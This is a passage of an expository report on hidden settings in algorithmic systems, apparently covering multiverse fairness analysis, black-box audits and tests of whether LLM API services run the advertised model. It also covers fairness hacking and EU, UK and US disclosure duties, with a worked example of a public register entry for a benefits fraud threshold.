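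Simson and colleagues applied the method to fairness. Their models used American survey data to predict whether people under 65 with low incomes have public health insurance, and they varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as inputs | 4 |
| Which racial groups to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numerical inputs | 2 |
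| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to split the data into training and test sets | 4 |
| Cutoff for the final prediction | 3 |

Combining the options in every possible way gives 61,440 models. Each model's unfairness score is the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. A score of 0 means that all groups have the same rates, and 1 is the worst possible score.

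The unfairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, which is less alarming than it sounds. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0, and the smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people could raise a score to 1. More importantly, most models performed about equally well overall but differed widely in fairness. The correlation between accuracy and unfairness was only 0.19.

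### Finding the most influential decisions

To rank the decisions, Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in the scores among the decisions and their interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one decision depends on another. Here is a miniature example with two ways of splitting the data and two cutoffs:

| Unfairness score | Cutoff A | Cutoff B |
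| --- | --- | --- |
| Split 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Split 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.3 for split 1 and 0.7 for split 2, and this difference accounts for 80% of the variance. Both cutoffs average 0.5, so the cutoff on its own accounts for none. The interaction between split and cutoff accounts for the remaining 20%. Someone who read only the cutoff's own share would think the cutoff didn't matter, although changing it moves the score by 0.2 with either split.

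In the real study, how the data were split accounted for 37.5% of the variance, its interaction with the cutoff for 31.3%, and the cutoff alone for 8.1%. None of the other 508 possible effects reached 1%. One cutoff classified the lowest-scoring 10% of people as uninsured. Models using it were the least fair when the split kept the same share of insured people in the training and test sets, and the fairest on average with any other split.

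Surprisingly, the train-test split matters most. It determines which people the model learns from and which people it is tested on, so some of its influence may be on the measurement rather than on how the model treats anyone. Repeating the whole analysis with five random seeds gave very similar rankings, so one unlucky split is an unlikely explanation. Simson and colleagues don't claim that the same decisions would matter most in other systems.

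### What a full search costs

Ten settings with three options each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If each run takes ten minutes, one computer needs 410 days. An eleventh setting would triple that. Cheaper designs run only some of the combinations:

| Design | Runs | Time | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination | 59,049 | 410 days | Only settings and options not on the list |
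| Change one setting at a time | 21 | 3.5 hours | All interactions |
| Change one or two settings at a time | 201 | 34 hours | Interactions among three or more settings |
| Random 1% of combinations | 590 | 4 days | Effects that need a rare combination |

Changing one setting at a time is a sensible start, but it can make two important settings look unimportant. If two lines of a prompt both tell a model to be brief, removing either one may change nothing because the other still works. Anthropic's line-by-line test of its prompt could have missed such a pair. Changes that look beneficial separately can also cause problems together, as may have happened with several changes to ChatGPT that OpenAI tested separately.

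Random sampling can detect interactions if enough runs contain the relevant combination. A particular combination of three settings appears in about 22 of the 590 runs, and a particular combination of five in only two or three. If harm occurs only when all ten settings have particular values, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including that case.

Simson and colleagues tested this approach by repeatedly drawing random samples from their results. Estimates of each decision's importance based on 1% of the models had a correlation of 0.996 with estimates from the full set. The order of the minor effects was much less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.53, which rose to 0.94 with a 20% sample. A small sample therefore seems to be enough to find the few settings that matter most. The office could then run every combination of the top four settings in 81 runs.

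Records from ordinary hyperparameter tuning are a poor substitute for a random sample, because many tuning programs concentrate on the settings that have worked best so far and do few runs in the rest of the range.

Variance decomposition makes the runs easier to interpret, but it has weaknesses. A setting can account for 40% of the variation even when the total variation is trivial, and a serious harm in one rare combination of settings adds little to the total. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that many rankings of settings come from a second, simpler model fitted to the results, and can be wrong if that model fits badly. An auditor should therefore also look directly at the combinations with the worst results for each group.

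### Newer applications

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) used multiverse analysis to re-examine published social science, including a study based on text classification. An older, simpler method did about as well as several of the deep-learning methods. One language model failed completely in 36 cases, and several others didn't give answers in the required format. These failures belong in the results, because leaving them out makes a method look more dependable than it is.

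AI agents may make it easier to find alternative choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) assigned agents different outlooks and had them analyze the same data, and they reached different but defensible conclusions. The conclusions also depended on which language model the agents used, so for an auditor who relies on agents, the choice of model is another setting that can affect the results.

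People without technical training can help narrow the options. Simson reports that their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were particularly good at preventing groups from being removed from the data.

### Tests without access to the code

Outsiders can't change most settings, but they can change what they send to a system. If it returns scores, they can do a threshold sweep by calculating the errors for each group at every possible threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's table lists these errors for five thresholds.

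If the system returns only decisions, outsiders can still search for its cutoff. Suppose an online lender rejects an applicant with an income of $20,000 and accepts an otherwise identical one with $30,000. A tester tries $25,000, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten more applications narrow the cutoff to a range of about $10, provided a higher income never hurts an applicant.

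Repeating the search with a different postcode or first name makes it a test with paired inputs, which differ in only one detail. If the cutoff is $24,000 for one name and $27,000 for the other, the name affects the cutoff. OpenAI's goblin investigation similarly compared answers to the same task. But changing only the name can miss discrimination through other facts, such as employment gaps, which are more common among women.

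Repeated queries show how much of a difference is noise. If a chatbot changes its advice in 3% of cases when the tester sends the same question twice, and in 3.5% when only the patient's sex is changed, the extra half a percentage point is weak evidence of bias. The tester should also check whether the changes mostly favor one sex, because noise would favor each about equally. Sending the same list of candidates in several orders can reveal a tie-breaking rule that depends on position.

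### Is the service running the stated model?

These tests describe the model that answered, which may not be the one the company advertises. Many companies run open models such as Llama for customers, and they can save money by quantizing them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers to each prompt from both, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

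average matches within the trusted copy's answers + average matches within the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two.

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets many times, and counts how often the distance is at least 12.

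In simulations with changes such as quantization and watermarking, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven services gave significantly different answers from the models Meta had published. One service's answers differed from those of Meta's Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

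Passing the test doesn't prove that a company left the model alone. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, yet its services passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper discloses.)

A company could also try to recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using ordinary-looking prompts and sending each one to the service only once. The test uses the trusted copy to score how predictable the words in the service's answer are, then ranks that score among those of many answers the copy gives to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks suggest a substitution.

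Other methods watch for changes over time. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that these give stronger guarantees than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. At one model's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. But only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace reported probabilities.

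A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without probabilities. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. At temperature zero, rounding makes the reply start sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other. If it later settles on one of them, something about the system has probably changed. Eight of 53 services changed in this way within 23 days. In one case, the company's public log confirmed that it had replaced the model.

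Substitution seems to be a bigger problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 models sold by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. One model answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through its official service but about 37% through the resellers. The study also found 187 research papers that had used such resellers, so some published findings about a model's safety may describe a different model. It cautions that the identity test is probabilistic and can't show that a reseller meant to deceive anyone.

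More reliable checks need the company's help. In *DiFR* (2025), the company and the tester use the same random seed, which leaves so few legitimate differences that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company must prove how far its answers depart from the stated model, with an allowance for harmless rounding differences.

None of these methods shows whether a detected change matters to anyone. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked some of the companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Auditors can best use these methods to decide when to repeat the tests on groups and refusals.

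### Searching for a setting that passes

A developer can use the same search to make an unfair system look fair. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking and show that it doesn't require changing the model. They evaluated each of their 61,440 models in 28 ways, which differed in whether they merged racial groups, which groups they excluded, and which part of the population they used. For 94.5% of the models, the unfairness score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One reasonably typical model scored 0.638 in the main evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

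Merging groups can hide large gaps between them. Suppose a model finds 80% of the eligible people in the majority, 85% of the 90 eligible people in one minority, and 30% of the 10 in another. If the two minorities are merged, their combined rate is 79.5%, almost the same as the majority's. If all three groups are reported separately, the largest gap is 55 points, between the two minorities.

Some of the 28 evaluations are hard to defend, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding groups. But an outsider who sees only one score can't tell whether the developer chose a defensible evaluation or the most flattering one.

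Searching among models is more complicated, because it can do good. If two models are equally accurate and one treats groups more equally, the developer should usually prefer it. But an unfair model can pass a fairness test by chance, especially when many models are tried. If 28 equally unfair models each have an independent 10% chance of passing a test on a small sample, there is a 95% chance that at least one will pass. Testing the chosen model once on data not used in the search will usually reveal this.

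### Registering settings and reporting every result

One defense is for the developer to register the settings before seeing any results, by recording the groups, the fairness measure, the test data, the cutoff and the alternatives in a dated document that nobody can edit later. *Making Uncertainty Visible* registered its analysis decisions this way. Registration is weaker if the developer already has the test data, because it can try different settings privately and then register the ones that gave the best result. An independent auditor should therefore keep the data until the plan is final.

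The other defense is to report the full range of results, as Cong and Luong did on a small scale by averaging over tie-breaks. A developer who reports a score of 0 would then also have to show that the same model scores 0.638 in another reasonable evaluation. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the complete results alongside the system.

Full reporting can also mislead, because someone chooses which alternatives to test. A developer could vary twenty settings that hardly matter, leave out the two that do, and present the narrow range of results as proof of robustness. Publishing the code and the list of settings makes this easier to catch, since critics can add the missing settings and rerun the analysis.

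Published papers often omit even basic details about their settings. A review of 64 machine-learning papers in three leading political science journals, published from 2016 to 2021, found that 49 didn't describe how the researchers had tuned their hyperparameters. Thirty-six didn't give the final values, and only 13 gave both the values and the tuning method. The review covered the papers and their appendices but not the accompanying code, so some of the missing values may be public. But the journals' reviewers usually don't examine that code, so they couldn't easily have judged whether a different setting would have changed the conclusions.

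## Disclosure duties and who should decide

Researchers can legally leave their settings out of a paper, but the law increasingly requires companies and public bodies to record or publish how their systems work. Three familiar settings illustrate how much these duties cover: the benefits office's fraud threshold of 0.8, X's weight of 13.5 for a reply, and the file order that broke ties between scholarship applicants.

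### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, including many used in policing, hiring and public benefits, to write technical documentation before putting them on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including:

- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters"
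- trade-offs in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements
- accuracy for specific groups of people, and potentially discriminatory impacts
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

The fraud threshold probably belongs in this file, because it is a design choice that affects accuracy for each group. But Annex IV doesn't explicitly require the developer to list the alternatives it rejected.

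Even a conscientious developer's documentation would probably not mention that the software breaks ties by file order. A programmer who never thought about ties can't give reasons for how the software breaks them. Tests for discriminatory impacts might reveal the problem, but only if the file order happened to favor a group the developer tested.

These rules do not cover X's weight. *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) notes that the European Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act left them out. A chatbot's reward weights come under a separate annex for general-purpose models. That annex has similar wording on design choices and has applied to new models since August 2025.

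According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' guide *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*, the file's main purpose is to demonstrate compliance and to inform national authorities and the organizations that use the system. Annex IV doesn't require publication, so a claimant whose payments stop wouldn't see the file. The file covers changes made by the developer, but if the benefits office later lowered the threshold to 0.6, Annex IV wouldn't clearly require anyone to record that.

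The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the fraud software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

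### The Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU, the explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

The article requires platforms to give reasons but not numerical weights. For example, X could write that replies matter more than likes because they start conversations, without revealing that its 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* adds that search engines are exempt from this duty and that platforms needn't describe every parameter. A tie-breaking rule would rarely count as a main parameter. Verfassungsblog (2023), a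 constitutional law blog, called the article progress but said its usefulness would depend on how people interpret it.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also publish risk assessments and independent audits, although they can remove confidential material from the public versions if they give regulators the full reports. Approved researchers can also request data. Söderlund and colleagues consider this kind of oversight especially important because individual users can't observe a recommender system's large-scale effects. That seems right, since a user who learns that replies count heavily still can't tell whether hostile posts are spreading further, but a regulator with the data and enough staff could find out.

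Meta's threshold for hiding comments is a moderation setting, so Article 27 doesn't cover it. The largest platforms do have to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language of EU member states. Arabic isn't one of those languages, so these reports wouldn't have shown how many harmless Arabic comments Meta hid when it lowered the threshold to 25%.

### British and American duties

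The UK's public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't excuse the force's failure to check.

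The duty applies before a public body makes a decision, which is a strength. But it requires the body only to consider equality, not to reach a particular result or publish a threshold. The police chiefs who returned to a lower match threshold in 2024 knew about the bias, so they could argue they had given it due regard. Anyone who disagreed would have had to learn about the secret setting and then go to court.

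American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, focus instead on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, for example the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. These laws may lead a company to publish the level of ability at which it treats a model as dangerous, but they don't require it to publish how heavily it rewards a chatbot for pleasing users.

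| Law | Fraud threshold | Ranking or reward weight | Accidental tie-break | Who would learn of it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Probably | Partly, in high-risk systems | Probably not | Authorities and perhaps the buyer | Before sale, from December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | No | Reasons, but not the number | No | The public | While the platform uses it |
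| UK equality duty | Consider its effects, but no duty to publish | The same, for public bodies | Only if someone notices it | A court, if someone sues | Usually after harm |
| US state frontier laws | No | Only if it bears on catastrophic risk | No | The public and state officials | Before harm for safety plans, after it for incident reports |

### Policy bought from a vendor

When a public agency buys software, the vendor often chooses its settings, and disclosure laws don't determine who should. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that American agencies hand over policy decisions this way without the usual safeguards. An agency that adopts a policy generally has to give reasons and often has to invite public comments, but contracts are exempt from the federal rules on public comment, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. An agency that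 buys software with a preset threshold also acquires a policy on false alarms, which its staff may never have discussed.

Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how to measure its success.

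This ignorance can also obstruct legal challenges. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to the use of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, in his sentencing. After the state's highest court ruled on the case, it was still unclear how the tool used gender. The federal government's lawyer cited that uncertainty as a reason for the US Supreme Court not to hear the case, and the Court declined it.

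In 2002, the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores serving East African Muslims from accepting food stamps because its fraud software had flagged their sales. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. But many customers shopped in groups, bought a lot at once because they lacked transportation, and ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. Whether to apply one definition of normal shopping to everyone is a policy question, and people who knew these communities could have warned the department.

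Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policymaking, which means giving reasons, consulting experts and involving the public. They also propose contestable design, in which software shows its value-laden settings to the staff who use it and lets them question and adjust the results. HunchLab, a program that predicts where crime will happen, lets each community decide how serious one type of crime is compared with another. Mulligan and Bamberger would have Amazon's Rekognition display the match threshold prominently and move away from the 80% default, so that police have to choose a value.

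Requiring an agency to choose seems sensible, but letting each employee choose would mean treating similar claimants differently. If one caseworker sets the fraud threshold at 0.7 and another at 0.9, a claimant with a score of 0.8 would have payments suspended by the first but not the second. It would be fairer for the agency to set one public threshold and for staff to report cases where it leads to the wrong decision.

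Those reports would need to cover claims on both sides of the threshold. Mulligan and Bamberger describe research in which radiologists caught many of a program's false alarms but rarely re-examined mammograms it had marked as normal, so they also missed nearly all the cancers it had missed. Caseworkers who review only suspended claims would likewise find wrongful suspensions but not missed frauds, and their feedback would tend to push the threshold up.

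### What developers could write down

Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, propose that developers answer eight questions while designing a model:

1. What is the model meant to achieve?
2. What are good examples of the desired behavior?
3. Which features of those examples are relevant?
4. What kinds of patterns should the model use, and how complex are they?
5. How will competing models be compared?
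6. How will the search for a model work?
7. How should the output be presented?
8. How will performance be evaluated in actual use?

The relative seriousness of errors belongs under question 5 and a threshold under question 7. Writing the answers in advance also helps distinguish a bug from a choice. If the scholarship programmer had written "lottery among tied applicants", anyone could have seen that awarding places in file order was a mistake.

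The questions work less well for settings that look purely technical. Enni and Assent treat the search method in question 6 mainly as a matter of efficiency and effectiveness. But clipping limits and the order of the training data also fall under that question, and the experiments on classifiers showed that both can change which groups a model serves badly. A developer could therefore answer question 6 carefully without mentioning those groups.

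Their example answer to question 7 has a similar gap. In it, a fictional photo-sorting program returns the most probable label because the task requires a label, not a probability. That explains why the program must give an answer, but not what it should do when two labels are almost equally likely.

Judson and Feigenbaum propose explanatory reviews that cover a whole technique instead of a single system. A review of differential privacy, for example, would explain to engineers, lawyers and policymakers what ε does, which variants suit which purposes, and which parts of the choice are mathematical and which are social. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, who found that some practitioners had chosen ε arbitrarily, suggested a public registry of ε values. Judson and Feigenbaum think a registry could lead to good defaults over time, but they also think the need for one shows how little anybody knows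 about choosing ε.

The two proposals complement each other. A census official could answer one of the eight questions with "ε = 19.61", and most readers would need a review to understand it. But neither makes clear who approved a setting or when that person must reconsider it.

### A sample register entry

A public register could add this information. Here is an entry for the benefits office's threshold, with invented figures:

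| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Setting | Fraud probability above which the software suspends payment |
| Value | 0.8 from 1 March 2027 (the vendor's default was 0.5) |
| Claims exactly at 0.8 | Paid |
| Reason | The office considers one wrongful suspension as bad as four missed frauds |
| Alternatives tried | 0.7 and 0.9, on 20,000 past claims, of which 1,000 were fraudulent |
| Honest disabled claimants suspended, out of 4,000 | 36 at 0.7; 20 at 0.8; 8 at 0.9 |
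| Other honest claimants suspended, out of 15,000 | 53 at 0.7; 36 at 0.8; 18 at 0.9 |
| Frauds missed, out of 1,000 | 400 at 0.7; 500 at 0.8; 670 at 0.9 |
| Approved by | The director of benefits, after consulting claimants' groups |
| Disagreement | The fraud team preferred 0.7 |
| Review | 1 September 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model |

Readers can check the decision against the stated reason. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch another 100 frauds but suspend another 33 honest people, which the office considers as bad as missing 132 frauds. Raising it to 0.9 would spare 30 honest people, which the office considers as good as catching 120 frauds, but it would miss another 170 frauds. So 0.8 is the best of the three thresholds by the office's standard.

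The entry also shows that, at 0.8, the software wrongly suspends 5 in every 1,000 honest disabled claimants, about twice the rate for others. The office might prefer not to publicize this difference. The stated reason doesn't justify it, so the office would have to defend it or look for its cause.

### Objections

A large system can have hundreds of settings, and a register that listed them all would make the important ones hard to find. But a few settings may account for most of the effect, as they did in Simson and colleagues' analysis. An agency could therefore publish full entries for the settings that prove influential in its tests, and a plain configuration file for the rest so outsiders can check for omissions.

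Companies also object that their settings are trade secrets. Judson and Feigenbaum report that developers increasingly keep hyperparameters private for this reason, and agencies have used the same argument to refuse public records requests. The argument is much stronger for the reward weights of a commercial chatbot, which competitors could copy, than for a threshold that a public office chose. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how the vendor calculates the score from knowing that the office suspends payments at 0.8. For settings with real commercial value, the Digital Services Act's compromise seems reasonable, with a full report for regulators and a redacted one for the public.

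Some disclosures would help people cheat. If an office announced that it checks every claim above $500, fraudsters would claim $499. A threshold on a score is harder to exploit, because claimants don't know their own scores or how to lower them. Knowing the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition threshold wouldn't help a wanted person much in evading it. Ranking weights are riskier to disclose, since spammers who know that replies count heavily can arrange for fake ones. Platforms could limit that risk by publishing only their broad priorities and the measured effects, and giving the exact weights to auditors. A lottery among tied applicants is safe to announce because nobody can prepare for it.

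The hardest objection is that officials may not know enough to choose well. Mulligan and Bamberger proposed that agencies share technical experts, on the model of 18F, a US government technology team. The government closed 18F in March 2025, which shows that this solution depends on political support. Officials don't need to understand the fraud model to compare 33 more wrongful suspensions with 100 more detected frauds, provided someone competent has produced the figures. But a clear table of such figures isn't possible for every setting, since nobody can say, for example, how many people a higher ε would harm.

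### Have published settings changed decisions?

There is little evidence on the effects of disclosure duties, and none of the cases here compares similar organizations with and without a duty to publish. Wisconsin's highest court requires reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that nobody had validated it on the state's population. Mulligan and Bamberger say it is unknown whether judges understand what that means. Auditors questioned the "rather arbitrary" cutoffs in Allegheny County's model only after the county had replaced that version.

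A clearer case is Anthropic's reversal of Claude Code's default effort level after complaints, though a bug may have caused some of them.

The 2020 census is a good example of public comments changing a number. In April 2021 the Census Bureau released trial statistics with a privacy-loss parameter, ε, of 12.2. In June, after feedback from people who use census data, it raised ε to 19.61 to make the figures more accurate. This multiplied the worst-case factor for privacy loss, e^ε, by about 1,650. People who wanted better statistics could compare the trial figures with the ones they needed and ask for improvements, but people who wanted more privacy would first have had to work out what an ε of 12.2 meant.
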